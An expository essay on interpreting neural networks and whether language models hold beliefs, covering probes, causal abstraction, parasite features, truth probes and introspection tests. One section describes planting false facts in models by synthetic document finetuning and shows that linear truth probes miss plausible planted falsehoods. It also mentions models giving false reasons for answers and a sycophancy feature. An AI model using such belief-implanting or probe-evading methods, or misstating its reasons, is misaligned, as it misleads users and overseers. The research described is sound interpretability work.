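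The training games alone could not determine which square each symbol stands for. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The rotation sends c4 to f5. Since the training games were random, each was as likely as its rotated counterpart. So, apart from accidents of sampling, nothing in the games favours interpreting a given symbol as c4 rather than f5. Reflections in the two long diagonals give two more interpretations that work just as well.

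The rotation preserves the ordinary geometry of the board. With a permutation that didn't, we would have to replace "next to" with some contrived relation, as we did with in*. A causal theorist could say that the symbol stands for c4 because the program that generated the games used it for c4. That seems right, but it depends on the history of the symbols, which the probe doesn't measure.

### Information that a network never uses

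A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a competent language model. The neuron's activation is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. A probe could read the subject's gender off this neuron perfectly, but the neuron would have no effect on the output, just as the robot's bit b would have none if it were not wired to the motors.

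The input may also do most of the work. Since the moves determine the Othello board, a powerful enough probe could calculate the board from the moves with no network at all. Garg found a similar problem with probes for the locations of places in New York City. The letters in a place's name let a classifier account for 33% of the variation in location, while published probes of two versions of the language model Llama-2 accounted for 22% and 36%. Those probes are little evidence that either network has a map of the city. The case for a map of the world is better, because the published probes closed 63 to 77% of the gap above what names alone revealed. (Garg assumed a perfect best possible score here, so the percentages are rough.)

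To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change that information inside the network and watch the output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to something that overhears your game and calls out moves, nearly all of them legal. You then find that it has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board. To check whether it uses the seeds to choose its calls, you could replace one seed with the other sort and listen for moves that are legal only on the altered board. Researchers made similar changes to Othello-GPT by shifting its activations in the directions that the probes had identified, and the network's behaviour changed.

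### An interchange intervention step by step

A theory known as causal abstraction makes such tests more systematic. The idea is to propose an algorithm and check whether changing the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Let τ be a function that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every change i in a suitable set:

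τ(result of running the network with change i) = result of running the algorithm with change ω(i)

As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version of the theory therefore divides the neurons into non-overlapping groups and assigns at most one variable to each group.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input consists of four items. Are the first two equal, and does that match whether the last two are? The answer is "yes" if both pairs are equal or neither is. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables:

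- B1: whether x1 = x2
- B2: whether x3 = x4

It then answers "yes" if B1 and B2 have the same value. Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand that does the task. If each input is 0 or 1, its first layer computes:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

Let d = h1 + h2 and e = h3 + h4, so that d is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and e does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers compute:

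y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

Suppose we think that h1 and h2 together correspond to B1. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's state with the state it would have had on another input:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair is equal and the second is not.
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0). The first pair is unequal and the second is equal. Record h1 and h2.
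3. Run the network on the base input again, but replace h1 and h2 with the recorded values before the later layers use them.
4. Do the same with the algorithm, replacing the base value of B1 with its source value.
5. Compare the answers.

| Run | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Network's output | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | No |
| Source input | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) | No |
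| Base input with B1 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (yes) | Yes |

The network answers "no" to each input on its own but "yes" after the exchange, because it now has the activations for two unequal pairs. We could not have predicted this from a probe that detected only a correlate of B1 with no effect on the output. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, and the network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them. Researchers call the proportion of matches the interchange-intervention accuracy.

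Trained networks usually spread information across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no suitable grouping of neurons in a network trained on this task, but found a suitable grouping of coordinates after rotating the space of activations. A rotation replaces the original neurons with new coordinates, each a mixture of those neurons. We can then exchange the values of some new coordinates and rotate back. A rotation is a simple example of an alignment map between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search learns such a map by adjusting it until interchange interventions have the effects expected from the algorithm.

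### A theorem that makes every algorithm fit

If the computer may learn a rotation, why not something more flexible? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the alignment map, the test is trivial. The theorem assumes that:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
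3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map, as long as the changes come from interchange interventions. This is roughly because the activations in a layer identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore contain a table of what the algorithm would do in each case, and can send each combination of exchanged parts to activations that produce the required output. Such a map must contain detailed information about both the algorithm and the network, which the paper describes as extreme overfitting.

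Sutter and colleagues then tested how much this freedom matters in practice. They trained small networks on the equality task, with each item a list of four numbers, and the networks got more than 99% of answers right. With non-linear maps, agreement with the algorithm that computes both equalities was close to perfect in every layer. With rotations, agreement fell substantially in the third layer. From the rotations alone, one might have concluded that the network no longer kept the two equalities separate by that point.

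In untrained networks with random settings, the most complicated map gave an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The theorem does not predict this, because a random network cannot do the task and so violates the fifth assumption. Much of the competence presumably came from the map.

The researchers also tested four sizes of the Pythia language model. In the task, two people appear in a sentence, say Juana and Kristi. Kristi then gives something away, and the model has to predict that Juana receives it. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appeared. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm could be made to fit all four, and it fitted randomly initialised models perfectly.

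Some attempts failed, however. One algorithm for the equality task copied the first item and then computed the answer in one step. The theorem implies that some map makes this algorithm fit the network, but the researchers reached only about 50% agreement. Further experiments suggested that their non-linear map was too small. In the task with Juana and Kristi, maps trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with other names.

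### How far the comparison with Putnam goes

Sutter and colleagues' theorem resembles Putnam's model-theoretic argument. Each sets a test that an interpretation has to pass, places no other restriction on interpretations, and shows that the test excludes almost nothing. Putnam's argument assumes a consistent theory and a world with enough things in it, while the theorem assumes a network that has enough neurons and does not discard information about its input. In each case, a restriction on the allowed interpretations would block the result, but the restriction needs a justification.

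But an alignment map has to predict what the network does when someone changes its activations, which is harder than making a fixed set of sentences true. Reinterpreting the word "causes" can't satisfy this requirement, because the investigator actually intervenes on the network and observes the output. The theorem shows that even this stronger requirement is not enough.

An overfitted alignment map, which works only for certain names, fails when an investigator tries others, whereas no new evidence about which sentences are true can rule out Putnam's swap of the key and the mug under in*. This makes the practical problem for neural networks more tractable than the problem of reference.

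The theorem also takes the meanings of the inputs and outputs as given and concerns which algorithm connects them. Even if we know that h3 and h4 correspond to the variable for whether x3 and x4 are equal, it doesn't follow that h3 and h4 represent two faces as having the same expression. That depends on whether x3 and x4 represent faces, a question Geiger and colleagues explicitly set aside. Even if someone found the one correct algorithm, it would stay the same if we permuted what the inputs stand for.

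(Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with a different argument of Putnam's, from 1988, which concerned what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.)

### The reply from explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't conclude that causal abstraction is useless. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map fits the algorithm to the network, because such a map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that many true claims of this kind explain very little.

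In their example, a system computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and separately records whether the first two are equal, but never computes whether the last two are. We can still define that missing variable from the two the system has, since the last two inputs are equal if and only if the recorded value matches the final answer. Described this way, the system implements the algorithm with B1 and B2, although changing B1 now requires replacing part of the system's mechanism as well as a value. Many people would deny that the system uses this algorithm to solve the problem.

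According to Geiger and colleagues, this reaction is about explanation. We usually want to know what an agent will do with inputs that nobody has tried, or after further training, rather than just understand a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child succeeds with pairs of shapes and faces. If she is using B1 and B2 in a general way, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this.

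Some evidence suggests that less contrived maps help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), who used only linear maps to locate variables and could then predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. An example of such a prediction is whether a model that can tell if a price lies between two numbers can still do so when the price is in Turkish lira.

Another argument for linear maps is that a layer typically multiplies activations by weights and adds up the results, so the next layer can easily use anything that a linear map can read. Sutter and colleagues found that as one Pythia model learned to predict who received the gift, the fit of a linear map improved roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas their most complicated map fitted almost perfectly from the start. They had the intuition that this supports linear maps but admitted that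 they could not turn it into an argument.

Some networks encode information non-linearly. In small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, the direction of a symbol's activation vector encodes its identity, and the vector's magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who mostly look for linear representations could easily miss non-linear ones. Linearity therefore seems a reasonable working assumption, which we could drop for a particular network if a non-linear map predicted its behaviour better.

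### Exceptions and mistakes

Geiger and colleagues follow criteria that Jacqueline Harding summarised in 2023. They hold that a state represents a property, in the context of a task, if the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. An interchange intervention can test the first two conditions, but the third is harder to test, which is a problem when the fit is perfect.

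Suppose a network handles every pair of shapes correctly except one, a square and a rectangle that is very nearly square. For that pair, it enters the internal state it normally has for equal shapes and gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with a variable for "equal, or this square with that rectangle" fits the network better than one with a variable for "equal". On that interpretation the network has made no mistake, although we would like to say that it misrepresents the shapes as equal.

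This is another instance of the disjunction problem, in which the awkward shape plays the same role as the horse on a dark night. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation even though it fits less well, perhaps because a larger system treats the output as an error and tends to correct it. If so, interventions alone don't determine what a state represents. An investigator also has to decide which failures count as mistakes, which requires something like Fodor's asymmetric dependence or a theory of function.

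### When linear maps mislead

*Parasite Features* shows that a restriction to linear maps does not remove the danger either. Return to the model with an idle neuron for the subject's gender. Let g be that neuron's activation, and let n be a quantity that does affect the verb, so that the model continues with "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive. Take two sentences with singular subjects:

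- "The man next to the counter": g = −1, n = −0.5
- "The woman next to the counter": g = 1, n = −0.5

The model continues both with "is". Now describe its state with two new coordinates, a = g + n and c = n − g, which is a rotation apart from a change of scale. The base sentence, about the man, has a = −1.5 and c = 0.5. The source sentence, about the woman, has a = 0.5. If we give the base sentence the source's value of a and convert back, we get:

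n = (a + c) / 2 = (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5

After an interchange intervention, the model continues the sentence about the man with "are". This appears to show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses g. The map combined a direction that separates the two sentences with another that controls the output, and the paper calls this combination a parasite feature.

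Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models. They trained linear maps to find the nonsensical rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs in Pythia-1b, a model that handles number and gender correctly. The maps had strong effects of the kind the rule predicts.

Researchers had good reason to expect a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and they looked for it in Llama-3.1-8b. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If an intervention gives the first sum the carry value of the second, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect, but slightly more flexible linear maps succeeded.

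To test whether the model normally relied on the two dimensions they had found, the researchers deleted them. Its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model might have compensated for the loss, as networks sometimes do, but more likely it was not using those dimensions to carry digits. Controlling a model's output through a supposed variable is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and investigators should also check what happens when they remove the variable.

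### Whether two networks share an interpretation

Because it is hard to show which algorithm a network uses, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

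Their test makes variants of each of the two networks by changing components that don't affect how it does the task. It then measures how similar networks' internal states are by how well a linear function can transform one network's states into the other's. If a network's variants are consistently more similar to it than the other network is, the two networks probably work differently. If similarity does not distinguish the variants from the other network, the score is 1.

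Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting procedures. On the task with Juana and Kristi, Pythia and GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task in different ways.

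The method could save a lot of work, since understanding a small network might be enough to understand a large one. It depends on identifying the components that matter and on linear similarity being a good guide. It doesn't show what the shared states represent. Two household robots with identical memories would get a perfect similarity score even if they worked in different houses and their symbols stood for different keys.

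### Does similar geometry fix reference?

Networks that differ in design and training data can organise their activations in similar ways. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, large networks converge because they all come to approximate the structure of a single underlying reality.

Researchers measure convergence by giving two networks the same items, recording how similar each network's activations are for every pair of items, and comparing the results. Suppose one network processes photographs and the other processes captions. If the first has similar activations for a photograph of a cow and a photograph of a horse, and the second has similar activations for the two captions, this match counts towards the networks' alignment. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increased as networks became larger and better, even when one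 network processed text and the other processed images.

Landau and Keren object that alignment between networks does not show what their activations represent. Suppose two networks respond to horses on dark nights as they respond to cows. This shared confusion does not reduce their alignment, so the measurement cannot distinguish two networks that represent cows and make the same mistakes from two that represent a single category containing both cows and horses on dark nights. Landau and Keren also report a technical criticism by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. Once Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, though some more local similarities remained.

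The usual way to measure the similarity between two networks' states requires someone to supply pairs, such as a photograph and its caption. In principle, a computer could search for a match without them. If the pattern of distances among one network's states is irregular enough, there may be only one way to match it with the pattern in the other network. Matching without pairs would help inferential-role theorists answer the charge of circularity, because the search would find which symbols correspond and measure the similarity at the same time.

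However, it would match one network's states with another's, not with cows. The distances would be the same if the states that stood for cows in both networks stood for undetached cow parts instead, and so on for everything else. Symmetries can also leave the match itself undetermined. Two networks that learned Othello from the same sort of games might have almost identical geometry, and a search using only distances could still match c4 in one with f5 in the other.

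An unpaired match would be more informative if something else had already determined what one network's states were about. Suppose that cows cause a certain state in a network connected to a camera, and that a good causal theory implies that this state represents cows. If a state in a language model matches it, that is a reason to think the language model's state is about cows too, especially since the people who wrote its training text had seen cows. The causal theory would then explain why the first state refers to cows, and the shared geometry would only be evidence that the second does too.

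## Testing whether language models have beliefs

Unlike Othello-GPT, a large language model writes sentences that people can read, and many of them look like statements of what it believes. But a model might write "The key is in the chest" because it has worked out where the key is, because a user has asked for a story, or because it is copying the sentence from a document. The sentence means the same thing in all three cases, but it is natural to say that the model believes it only in the first.

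### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers uses the name "propositional interpretability" for the project of explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. Its main challenge, in his view, is to build a thought log, which would record a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. His sample log, for a system that is playing chess, has four entries:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
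| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

The first two entries explain the third, which explains the move. A more detailed log would show these links and the internal mechanism responsible for each entry.

If an agent also believes whatever follows from its beliefs, no log could list all of them. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most significant ones.

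Lewis's interpreter had much the same task with Karl. Investigators can come closer to her position with an AI system, because they can know nearly all the computational facts about it, but they still need a way to get from those facts to the entries in the log.

### Concepts without attitudes

One existing method, the sparse autoencoder, comes close to producing a log of concepts. It is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero number will correspond to one recognisable feature. In 2024 Anthropic researchers applied the method to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding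 activity in the model, it kept mentioning the bridge.

Suppose a log of this kind for the chess system listed *queen*, *f8* and *win*. The system might have the goal of moving its queen to f8, or it might judge that its opponent is about to win by moving a queen there. These attitudes would lead to different moves, but the list would be the same. Some units may also not stand for concepts. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

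Feng and colleagues (2024) got closer to whole propositions. They trained one probe to find people's names in a language model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name went with which country. If a text places Greg in Italy and Maria in Peru, this method can recover LivesIn(Greg, Italy), whereas a list of the four active concepts would fit the opposite pairing equally well. The result still doesn't specify an attitude. Researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about the system's goals.

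### Information, use and error

Chalmers states the principles of information and use roughly as follows:

- Information: a state represents something if it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions, which might be those of evolution or training.
- Use: a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

He thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use works better for these but often leaves several interpretations open.

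Causal tracing depends almost entirely on use, whereas probes depend mainly on information. Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find which activations mattered most when the language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then adjusted the model at that point so that it answered "Rome". The adjusted model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could use that belief to complete either sentence, so the researchers had probably changed something narrower than a belief.

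Jacqueline Harding's third condition is that the state must be able to misrepresent. Chalmers regards this as a test that a theory of content must pass, rather than something that helps determine a state's content. Either way, the condition helps an investigator, because what is true and what the model takes to be true differ only when the model is wrong. If an internal state matched the facts for every sentence she tried, she could not tell which of the two it tracked.

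### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements that a representation in a language model must meet to count as belief-like:

1. Accuracy. It is generally right about the truth of sentences on subjects the model knows about.
2. Coherence. It respects logical relations. For example, if it marks a sentence as true, it marks the sentence's negation as false.
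3. Uniformity. The same representation marks truth across different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
4. Use. The model relies on it in working out what to write.

A representation can meet each requirement to a different degree. The accuracy and use requirements are close to the conditions of information and use, while coherence and uniformity concern how a model's beliefs fit together. Meeting one requirement is not enough. For example, a probe that classified every sentence without "not" as true and every sentence with "not" as false would never give a simple sentence and its negation the same answer. It would be coherent in that respect, but it would classify "Paris is in Japan" and every other false sentence without "not" as true.

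Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs don't work on it. Suppose you offer to pay someone according to the probability x that she announces for a sentence. She gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the sentence is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If her real credence is p, she expects:

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + p² − (x − p)²

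This is greatest when x = p, so she does best by announcing what she really thinks. A language model cannot receive the payment and may not care about money.

Sceptics object that a language model has no beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do that. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text, though whether any model tracks the truth in order to do so is an empirical question.

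### Probes for truth

If a model marks sentences as true or false, a probe might find the mark. Researchers built such probes in 2022 and 2023, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that the probes often failed on sentences containing "not", even when they did well on simple sentences without it.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first, t, is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. The second, a, is 1 if the sentence's subject often appears in text with the place the sentence mentions, and −1 if not.

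| Sentence | t | a |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

For the first two sentences t and a are equal, so training a probe on sentences like these cannot make it track t rather than a. If the probe tracks a, it classifies both of them correctly but gets both negated sentences wrong, because it measures association rather than truth. Adding negated sentences to the training set would solve this problem, but some other property might correlate with truth in the larger set.

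### Planting false facts

An investigator who wants to see whether a model can hold a false belief can try to give it one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with false claims such as that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is really 350°F. They compared three methods, mainly on the language model Llama 3.3 70B:

- Prompting, which puts a persuasive text in favour of the claim ahead of the user's question.
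- Mechanistic editing, which makes small, targeted changes to the parts of the network associated with a fact.
- Synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The first set of tests examined whether the models used the false claim in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, or an estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. After prompting or document training, the models usually relied on the claim, unless it was blatantly false. Mechanistic editing mostly failed to produce this effect.

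Next, the researchers tested whether the models would give up the false claim under pressure. They told a model that its training had just included something false, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. Prompted models often gave it up, but models trained on invented documents usually kept it, and some cited details from those documents to try to persuade their opponent. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason also made little difference.

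Slocum and colleagues count this persistence as a sign of deep belief. It does distinguish belief from a supposition adopted for one conversation. But part of a belief's role is that it tends to give way to good evidence against it, and the opponent in these debates pointed out real contradictions. A model that never gave way would meet that part less well, although 40,000 documents are also a lot of evidence in the belief's favor.

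The researchers then trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and checked that it also worked on other sets of simple statements. When they applied it to the edited models, it usually classified the planted claim as true and the correct one as false, whether the model had been edited by prompting or by document training. This is useful evidence about misrepresentation, because the probe's classifications reflected the edits to the model rather than the facts about cakes. However, the prompted models, unlike those trained on documents, abandoned the claim under pressure. The probe may therefore respond to whatever the model is treating as true for the moment, in which case it can't distinguish belief from supposition.

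Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not planted. Each probe learned to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects, including the planted falsehoods, and then had to classify statements about the remaining one. After document training, the results depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

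| Kind of falsehood | Example | Could the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| A recent event that the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
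| A blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

No linear probe of this kind could tell the most plausible falsehoods from things the model had really learned. When a probe does detect a planted fact, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe can be responding to something other than disbelief. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of those words.

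The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Chalmers would treat such a case as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief but may have something like one in certain contexts. He gives a similar reply to the complaint that language models are too unreliable to believe anything. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, that suggests a false belief, but if its answer changes with the wording, it may have no stable belief on that subject.

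### Paris or New York?

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model's knowledge conflicts with what a user tells it. For example, the user might write that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital of France. The paper tests one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires that beliefs guide a system's actions and that the system monitor those beliefs.

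They treated internal representations of Paris and New York as two competing beliefs. To measure how strong the first one was, they copied the activations from one layer, at one step of the model's reasoning, into a separate run of the same model. There the activations replaced the "x" in a sentence that promised to tell the user about x. If the text that followed mentioned Paris, that layer and step counted as one success. The dominance of Paris is the proportion of successes:

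dominance = successes / (number of steps × number of layers)

Suppose a model with 80 layers reasons for 10 steps, which gives 800 combinations of layer and step. If Paris can be recovered from 240 of them and New York from 400, Paris scores 0.3 and New York 0.5, and the model will probably answer "New York".

In experiments on Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, these scores changed with the source the researchers cited for the false claim and with their instructions about whom to trust. The scores also predicted the final answer. Amplifying one of the representations steered the answer between 66.7% and 85.4% of the time, which is good evidence that the model uses the representation, since changing it changed the answer.

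It is less clear that the state was a belief. A representation of Paris has no truth condition, and it becomes an answer only when combined with a question. In some trials the user also told the model to treat the user's input as authoritative, so a model that answered "New York" might only have been following instructions, as a person might in a game.

### Asking the model

A thought log would be much easier to compile if a model could report its own states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues grouped their dominance scores into three levels and gave each model examples labeled with their levels. The models then predicted the levels of new examples, often with accuracy well above chance, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models could monitor their own beliefs.

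Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested a simpler explanation. They trained a classifier to predict the same levels from two words, such as "France" and "Rome", as the network encodes them before any processing in context. The classifier had no access to the rest of the prompt or to the model's later states, but it did as well as the models or better:

| Model | Belief whose dominance was predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
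|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | The correct answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3 70B | The false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3 27B | The correct answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3 27B | The false answer | 42% | 50% |

A model could therefore have made its predictions from the words in the question, perhaps by how common they are, without access to its own states.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a vector representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it had detected an injected "thought". The model sometimes reported the injection and rarely reported one that had not happened. But it might have detected only that something was unusual. To check, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B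 and Qwen-3-32B often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened.

These results count against using self-report to test for beliefs, but they do not show that the models lack beliefs. None of the conditions from Chalmers, Harding or Herrmann and Levinstein requires an agent to know what it believes, and many animals that seem to have beliefs cannot report any. The reasoning steps that a model writes before it answers have a similar weakness. They are already expressed as propositions, but Chalmers cites evidence from 2023 that models' explanations often give false reasons for their answers.

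### Do a language model's words refer?

Even if a language model has a state that plays the role of a belief about cows, it may have learned only from text and never seen a cow. Some philosophers and linguists doubt that such a model's words refer to anything.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defend this doubt with a story about a very intelligent octopus, retold in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). The octopus listens in on messages between two people stranded on islands, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the people. It can keep up a friendly chat but fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words with things it can't observe. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn what words mean from their form alone.

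The octopus's failure shows that it knows too little about the islanders' surroundings, but its words might still refer. You can ask what a quokka is without knowing anything about quokkas, and your word still refers to them, because you got it from people who got it from others who had seen quokkas. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this causal picture of reference to language models. The word "cow" in a model's training text goes back to people who used it to talk about cows, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's word to refer to cows too. Chalmers finds it arguable that models inherit meanings in this way.

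Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend a related view with the example of an imaginary network, SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her every calculation, but this doesn't answer her question, because the same starting network could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation if its designers had trained it on different data. The designers trained it on a database of past applicants and the scores that human assessors had given them. Cappelen and Dever think this causal history helps explain what the score means.

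Cappelen and Dever's view faces a difficulty from Kripke's account of names. Kripke held that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. If a language model needs such an intention, we would have to know its attitudes before we could tell what its words refer to. Cappelen and Dever answer that existing causal theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that we should look for a more general version that also fits AI systems. Training might then partly replace the intention, since it corrects a model whenever its use of a word departs from that of human writers.

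Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a model's words get their meaning from how its internal states relate to one another, as in inferential-role semantics, and so don't need causal contact with the world. Freire and colleagues doubt that a language model's processing resembles the inferences these theories describe. Even if it does, an inferential role inside the model fits many permuted interpretations.

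Inherited meaning does not by itself show that a language model has beliefs. Jumbo Grindrod uses Millikan's theory of functions to argue that the sentences a model produces have truth conditions. Freire and colleagues reply that this would not justify attributing mental states to the model. Someone who copies out a sentence in a language she doesn't know has written something true or false, but she doesn't thereby believe it. Requiring a model to have its own contact with the world may make more sense for its internal states than for its words. Models that also process images or control robots can meet part of that requirement, since cows can affect their states through a camera.

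If content is wide, an investigator who wants to compile a thought log has three options, according to Chalmers:

1. She can include facts about the system's environment among the evidence, though it may be hard to know in advance which ones matter.
2. She can record only narrow content, which you share with your double on Twin Earth.
3. She can use facts about the environment when she has them, and otherwise replace a word with a description, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water".

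The description usually omits little that is needed to predict what a system will do next, but it omits more that is needed to judge whether the system is right. Two household robots could have the same log entry, which places "the key used here" in the chest, and the entry could be true of one robot's house and false of the other's.

### Plans written in English

Language agents combine a language model with files that anyone can read, in which they store observations, goals and plans, usually in English. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it observes. The language model scores these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of giving a Valentine's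 Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs on most leading theories. Its behaviour is easy to predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, as Dennett requires. It also seems to satisfy Fodor's three conditions: the sentences in its memory are true or false, they help cause its behaviour, and common-sense psychology is a fairly good guide to that behaviour. They conclude that these agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

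However, a readable sentence in memory is not necessarily a belief. Suppose our household robot is a language agent and its memory file contains "The key is in the chest". The program might never select this sentence, which would then have no more effect than a bit with no wire to the motors. Or the file might be a list of jobs to do, which would make the sentence a goal. An investigator can test for both possibilities by changing "chest" to "drawer" and watching what the robot does. The sentence is working as a belief if the robot goes to the drawer to fetch the key, and as a goal if the robot moves the key from the chest to the drawer.

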